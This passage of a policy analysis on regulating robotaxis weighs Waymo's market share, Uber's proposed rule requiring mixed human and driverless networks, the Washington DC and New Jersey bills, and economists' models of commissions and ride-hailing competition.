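Companies have less reason to cut empty miles because other people on the road bear much of the harm. A charge could apply only to empty miles, unlike DC's proposed mileage tax. At 50 cents a mile, Waymo would pay about $1.40 a trip, based on its late-2025 average of 2.8 empty miles per trip. Reducing that average to two miles would save it 40 cents a trip. The charge would have to cover human drivers too, or a platform could avoid it by sending human drivers instead of robotaxis.

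A city could set standards for coverage and disability access, such as a maximum average wait in each neighborhood or a minimum number of accessible vehicles. A company could then meet them with its own cars, a contract with a taxi firm or a partnership with Uber. *Regulating Robotaxis* also proposes that robotaxi companies keep enough cars for emergencies, and that riders get access to competing networks in one place. An app that combined these networks would let riders compare a Waymo with a human driver without requiring the two to share a platform.

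A comparison app would not reproduce everything in Lian and van Ryzin's model, because each company would still dispatch its own cars. The model's shared platform dispatches all the cars together, so each rider is more likely to have one nearby. If joint dispatch brings large savings, a dominant robotaxi company might still refuse to take part because it earns more from a separate app. Riders would then pay more than they needed to, and voluntary partnerships would not fix this. That is the best argument for a mandate on service grounds, but it supports requiring a shared platform, not an 85% quota.

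Cities have little evidence on whether mixed networks serve riders and streets better. A study that DC's transportation department published in 2026 found "no established 'best practice'" for regulating robotaxis, according to Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer*. Researchers did most of the work in the second half of 2024, before Waymo spread to many more cities. California's mileage reports are more recent, but operators redact so much that Abdelhalim had to rely on statewide monthly totals.

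When Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta, researchers could study the effect on service as well as on drivers' pay. They would need the same records from Uber, Lyft and every robotaxi company, by neighborhood and hour: requests, cancellations, waits, fares, and miles driven while waiting, going to pickups and carrying passengers. They would also need separate counts of wheelchair-accessible rides and of refusals involving guide dogs. Both cities should start collecting this data before the launch. If waits, fares or empty miles then got worse than in similar cities, Uber would have evidence that separate apps harm the public. If the only change was that Waymo had more idle cars, only Waymo would lose money, and lawmakers would have no reason to forbid separate apps.

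## Whether the rule would prevent a monopoly or create a gatekeeper

A separate app could also harm the public if it let one company grow too large for others to compete with. Uber predicted that this would happen with Waymo in Washington. Uber's critics reply that a hybrid-network rule would put Uber between robotaxi companies and their riders, where it could charge for access. Both could be right, since one company might dominate driverless cars while another controls the app that riders use.

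### How much of the market Waymo has

Waymo leads in driverless rides. There is no complete national count, but Uber expected about 700 driverless cars on its platform by the end of 2026. Even if none of those were Waymo's, Waymo's own 4,000 would make up 85% of the combined total. That total excludes robotaxis on other companies' own apps, such as Tesla's.

Waymo's share of all ride-hailing is much smaller than its share of the robotaxi market, even in San Francisco, its strongest market. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* measures share by card spending, while the blogger Brandon Donnelly gives shares of trips that start and end inside Waymo's service area. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) cites the data company YipitData.

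| Source | Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly, trips in Waymo's area | End of 2024 | About the same as Lyft | 55% | 22% |
| Earnest Analytics, spending | January 2025 | Over 14% | Under 55% | 31% |
| Truslow and Higgins, rides in Waymo's area | June 2025 | 20.5% | | |
| The Star | June 2025 | 27% | Largest | Behind Waymo |

Shares measured inside Waymo's service area overstate its share of the citywide market, because they leave out trips it could not provide at the time, such as rides to the airport. In June 2025 it had only 6% of the market in its part of Phoenix, and less in Los Angeles and Austin. For California as a whole, Donnelly compares Waymo's one million paid rides in September 2025 with 25 to 27 million a month for Uber and Lyft, which gives Waymo a little under 4%. These figures are more than a year old, and Waymo has expanded a lot since.

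The sources disagree about whether Uber or Lyft lost more market share to Waymo in San Francisco. In Donnelly's figures, Uber's share fell from 66% to 55% between August 2023 and the end of 2024, and Lyft's fell from 34% to 22%, a loss of more than a third. In Earnest Analytics' figures, Uber lost about twice as many percentage points as Lyft. If Donnelly's figures are more accurate, Waymo's growth is weakening Lyft, the only large platform besides Uber that robotaxi companies could join.

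Riders who try Waymo don't seem to abandon Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 Uber customers in three markets who began using Waymo's app in late 2025. Their Uber trips fell 13.8% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, close to the 13.2% drop among customers who never used Waymo. The new Waymo riders still took about 16 of their 25 trips with Uber. They were unusually heavy users who chose Waymo themselves, so later customers may behave differently.

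Other robotaxi companies have entered the market on a small scale. Motional and Zoox are on Uber's app in Las Vegas, and Tesla has its own service in Austin. According to Truslow and Higgins, Tesla offered large discounts there in February 2026, but its riders waited about 120% longer than riders with Uber's human drivers. General Motors gave up on Cruise, once Waymo's main American competitor, after years of heavy spending.

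*Regulating Robotaxis* warns that the market may stay concentrated, because a large fleet spreads its fixed costs over more rides and can reach each rider sooner. Uber and Lyft can't raise fares much without losing riders to taxis, transit and private cars. A dominant robotaxi company would face the same limit until robotaxis had replaced those alternatives. Uber's warning is therefore reasonable for the long run, but no city with public figures was close to that point in 2025.

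### The six-month head start in Washington

The May version of the DC bill would have given Waymo a lead of at least six months, according to *Uber阻击Waymo垄断 DC自动驾驶新规掀行业大战* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the Chinese financial site 中财网. The six months match the 180 days of local testing that the bill required before a company could apply for a commercial permit, and Waymo had already done its testing.

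A newcomer might have needed more than the 180 days to drive the required 250,000 miles. Fox 5 DC reports that Waymo had been testing in the city for two years, and by July it had driven about 300,000 miles there. At that pace, 250,000 miles would take 20 months. A company could go faster with more cars, and 14 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish within the 180 days.

But nobody could have sold robotaxi rides through an app before January 1, 2028. If the law had taken effect in early 2027, a competitor that started testing that spring could have finished before Waymo sold its first ride. The delay would have hurt only companies that started late or tested slowly.

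A six-month lead with 200 cars would also have been small. Waymo still had only about 1% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco two years after its launch, according to Earnest Analytics.

The fees were a better basis for Uber's complaint. If each car gave 20 rides a day for the three years of the permit, $6 million in fees would be $1.37 a ride for a company with 200 cars and $9.13 a ride for one with 30. Few newcomers could have absorbed that. 中财网 reports that Tesla and other self-driving companies also objected to the fees and the local mileage requirement, and wanted the city to count testing done elsewhere.

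The November rewrite removed most of this advantage. A company with 30 cars would have paid $37,500, or about 6 cents a ride over three years, and Waymo would have had to start its test miles again without a safety driver. The rewrite allowed 200 cars per company and 800 in the city, so Waymo could have had at most a quarter of the permitted total. It shows that a city can respond to the monopoly concern without requiring human drivers.

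New Jersey's bill has a lower testing requirement, 50,000 supervised miles in the state, according to Ride AI. Its sensor rule is a bigger obstacle for Tesla, while Waymo's and Zoox's cars already comply. Senator Andrew Zwicker, the sponsor, says the rule is about safety and "not anti-Tesla". If the state added Uber's 85% quota, the sensor rule would shut out Tesla and the quota would shut out Waymo's app, which has no human drivers. Uber's other partners would then face neither of their largest competitors unless Waymo joined a mixed platform.

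### What Uber could charge for access

Uber's size lends some support to the charge that the rule would make it a gatekeeper. Uber still had more than half of the San Francisco market after Waymo's rise, and in most US cities its only large competitor is Lyft. eWeek notes that under the hybrid model Uber would keep control of dispatch, payments and access to riders.

Khosrowshahi's figure of 20% of bookings is a company-wide average. In spring 2026, Gridwise found a fee in San Francisco of only about 10% of the typical fare, down from about 18% two years earlier. The commission on robotaxi rides is secret, but it must depend partly on what the robotaxi company could earn without Uber.

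Suppose a robotaxi ride sells for $20 and costs the operator $12 to provide, which leaves $8 to divide. On its own app, the operator would keep $5, because it would have to advertise for riders and its cars would drive farther between trips. It won't accept less than $5 from Uber, so the two companies are bargaining over the remaining $3. If they split that evenly, Uber gets $1.50, a commission of 7.5%.

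Now suppose the law closes the operator's app and it has nowhere else to go. The companies are bargaining over the whole $8, and an even split gives Uber $4, or 20%. In general, if S is the amount to divide and A is what the operator could earn without Uber:

Uber's share = (S − A) ÷ 2

| | Operator's app is legal | Law closes the app |
|---|---|---|
| Rider pays | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Uber keeps | $1.50 (7.5%) | $4.00 (20%) |
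| Operator receives | $18.50 | $16.00 |
| Operator's margin after costs | $6.50 | $4.00 |

The rider pays the same, but $2.50 a ride moves from the operator to Uber. For 200 cars that each provide 20 rides a day, that is $3.65 million a year. Riders could lose later, because if the operator needed a margin of $5 a ride to pay for its cars, it would stop buying them and the city would have fewer robotaxis.

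The even split is only an assumption. Uber could hold out for more, since it often has a human driver who can take the same trip. Waymo also has leverage, because no other company can supply as many cars. In Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo could threaten to open its own app, it was Uber that complained about the financial terms.

Companies that could reach riders on their own, chiefly Waymo and Tesla, would lose bargaining power under the rule. A newcomer with 30 cars can't run a useful app, so it has almost no alternative to a shared platform with or without the rule, and its terms with the platform would hardly change.

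### Lyft, taxi apps and hired drivers

Lyft could limit what Uber charges. If Lyft offered to sell the same $20 ride for a 10% commission, the operator would keep $6 and would refuse any deal in which Uber took more than $2. The offer is plausible because Lyft already sells Waymo rides in Nashville. A taxi app could make the same offer, but it would have fewer riders, so the cars would probably be idle more of the time.

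Under the rule Uber requested in Washington, an operator might also have kept its own app by adding a few human drivers to it. The drivers would have cost something, but A would have stayed close to $5, and Uber would have gained little power.

The New Jersey quota would weaken all of these alternatives. In a market where Uber provides 700,000 human-driven rides a week and Lyft provides the other 300,000, the 85% rule would let Uber carry about 123,500 driverless rides and Lyft about 52,900. A company with 500 robotaxis, each providing 20 rides a day, would have 70,000 rides a week to sell. Lyft could not carry them all, however low its commission, so the company would need Uber for the rest.

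A small taxi app would have room for even fewer, and an operator that hired its own drivers would have to sell nearly six human-driven rides for each driverless one. The argument that the rule would create a gatekeeper is therefore strong against the New Jersey draft but fairly weak against the Washington request.

### What economists' models predict

In Lian and van Ryzin's model, only a shared platform lowers fares in every case. Their *Online appendix for “Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride-Hailing”* shows where the savings come from. The number of cars a network needs to serve d rides an hour is:

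n(d) = ã × d^(1/(r+1)) + t₂ × d

The first term is the number of cars waiting for a request or driving to a pickup. It depends on ã, a constant for how long pickups take, and on r, which measures how quickly pickups get shorter as more cars are free. The second term is the number of cars carrying riders, where t₂ is the length of a trip. With r at 0.4, a value from the paper's numerical examples, a network that doubles its rides needs only about 64% more cars waiting or driving to pickups. Any large network gets this advantage, including a large Waymo fleet on its own app.

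The model does not include a platform's commission. Drivers join until the fare, p, multiplied by the share of their time with a passenger, u, equals the hourly pay they require, w:

p × u = w

If the platform kept a share c of each fare, drivers would receive only the rest, and the condition would become:

(1 − c) × p × u = w

Raising c from 10% to 20% would then require a 12.5% higher fare to keep drivers' pay the same, if they stayed just as busy. So Lian and van Ryzin's result describes a shared platform that passes its savings on. It can't show what would happen if the law made Uber's platform hard to avoid.

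Such a law could also make it harder for robotaxi companies to get the promise of regular use that *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* recommends. A company that needs the platform has less power to insist on that promise than one that can refuse to join and use its own app instead.

Auyon Siddiq and Terry Taylor's *Ride-Hailing Platforms* models two competing platforms that set fares, drivers' pay and the size of their robotaxi fleets. As UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren’t Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains, a platform that has bought robotaxis must fill them, so it cuts fares, and its competitor follows. If the cars are expensive and competition for riders is intense, both platforms can make lower profits.

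In the same model, riders and drivers taken together lose when robotaxis are expensive and gain when they are cheap. The gains go to riders, while drivers lose either way. This is somewhat reassuring about a market with two mixed platforms, because competition between Uber and Lyft could still pass much of the benefit of cheap robotaxis on to riders. But both platforms in the model have their own access to robotaxis, so the model does not cover an independent company like Waymo that has to pay one of them to reach riders.

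The study closest to the present contest is *Evolution of Ride Services*, in which Noh, Tunca and Xu compare a platform that uses independent drivers with a robotaxi company that owns its cars and runs its own service. In larger markets, the platform often ends up with more riders, higher profits and shorter waits, even if its costs are higher. This is partly because a platform can quickly bring out more drivers by taking a smaller commission, according to Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). To expand, the robotaxi company has to buy more cars, and it loses money on them if fares fall.

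This result counts against Uber's monopoly argument, because if platforms with human drivers usually win, they don't need a law to protect them from Waymo. But Tunca and Xu say the result would change if robotaxis became much cheaper than drivers, which both Waymo and Uber are investing to achieve.

Noh and colleagues also find that when a robotaxi company with high costs enters a market where riders are impatient, the total supply of cars can fall, waits can lengthen, and society can be worse off despite the extra competition. That might justify keeping an inefficient operator out for a time, but not a rule that applies to all operators regardless of their costs.

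### Uber's mixed interests

Uber wants robotaxis to spread, but gradually and not through Waymo's app. Its investments in robotaxi companies and fleets will pay off only if driverless rides become common. But human drivers still provide nearly all its trips, so a sudden shift to an app it doesn't control would threaten most of its income. A few years' delay would give its partners time to catch up with Waymo. Axios describes Uber as trying to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead.

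The Next Web reports that Uber's AV Labs unit is fitting hundreds of cars with sensors to collect millions of miles of driving data, which Uber can share with robotaxi companies. Sharing the data could help competition, because a start-up with a small fleet rarely encounters unusual events on the road, and the data might save it years of driving. But a start-up that relied on Uber for data, investment and riders would find it hard to leave if Uber raised its commission.

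Uber's product chief, Sachin Kansal, says the company is "not in the race to be an L4 autonomy provider", which suggests that it could treat robotaxi companies neutrally. Its stakes in some of those companies and its plans to own fleets suggest that it might not. On a $20 ride, Uber might earn more from a car it owned than from a 7.5% commission from Waymo. It would then have a reason to give its own cars the best trips, and riders might not notice because they would see only the car that arrived.

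### Ways to open the market without requiring drivers

Lawmakers who fear a Waymo monopoly could first make entry cheaper by charging fees per car, as the November version of the DC bill mostly did, and by counting some of the miles a company had tested in other cities. A newcomer would still need some local testing, because Washington has motorcades and traffic circles that its cars may not have encountered elsewhere.

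Licensing law can also favor one business model by accident. Truslow and Higgins point out that many states and cities are drafting rules for a single company that owns its cars, runs the fleet and controls the app. The DC bill defined a network in much the same way. Legislators could write permits that allow the car and the app to come from separate companies, so that a hybrid network would be as easy to license as Waymo's service.

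*Regulating Robotaxis* recommends a ban on lock-in contracts, which might cover the exclusive agreement between Uber and Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. A ban could have allowed other pairings of apps and robotaxis in both cities sooner, though the companies might have invested less in depots without some guarantee of business.

A state could go further with a nondiscriminatory access rule, which would require any large platform to accept every licensed robotaxi company on the same commission and dispatch terms. The rule would help the newcomers that Uber says it wants to support, and limit Uber's ability to favor its own cars. It would be hard to enforce, because a platform can disadvantage a company by sending its cars slightly worse trips, and regulators would need detailed dispatch records to notice.

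The same duty could apply to a dominant robotaxi operator. Waymo could keep its own app, but once it passed a certain share of the market, it would also have to let Uber, Lyft and others sell its rides. Riders would get much of the benefit of a shared platform, and Uber would no longer fear losing access to Waymo's cars. Regulators would have to set the commission if the companies couldn't agree, and Waymo would still worry about how others routed its cars.

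If one company dominates anyway, *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes requiring it to have transparent fares and charge every rider the same for the same trip. The company could not then charge more to someone who had no other way home, but it could still overcharge everyone.

Competition might also have a safety benefit. Faults in Waymo's software have affected many of its cars at once, and a city with several independent systems would be less exposed to a fault in any one of them. *Regulating Robotaxis* suggests that developers might eventually combine such systems so that one could catch another's mistakes.

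None of these measures would protect drivers' incomes, so a lawmaker whose main concern was jobs would need something else as well.

### Evidence that would settle the two charges

High fares alone would not prove that Waymo had become a monopoly. It charged more than Uber in San Francisco in late 2025, but riders could choose the cheaper service. The evidence would be stronger if many human drivers quit in a city and Waymo's fares then rose without a matching rise in its costs. Regulators would also need to check whether other robotaxi companies entered when fares rose. If they stayed out despite cheap permits and available cars, Waymo's size would be the likely reason.

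To test the charge that the rule would make Uber a gatekeeper, regulators would need to see its contracts with robotaxi companies, including commissions, minimum payments and promises about how much it will use the cars. They could make confidential disclosure of these contracts a condition of a permit. It would then be useful to compare Uber's terms for operators that can sell rides themselves with its terms for operators that can't.

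If Uber and Waymo sign a new contract after Waymo opens its own app in Austin and Atlanta, regulators could compare Uber's commission with the one in the present contract. A lower commission would suggest that Waymo's app had limited Uber's power, and that a law closing such apps would raise what robotaxi companies pay to reach riders. If the commission stayed the same, the argument that the rule would make Uber a gatekeeper would be weaker, although the present commission may already reflect the threat of Waymo opening its own app.
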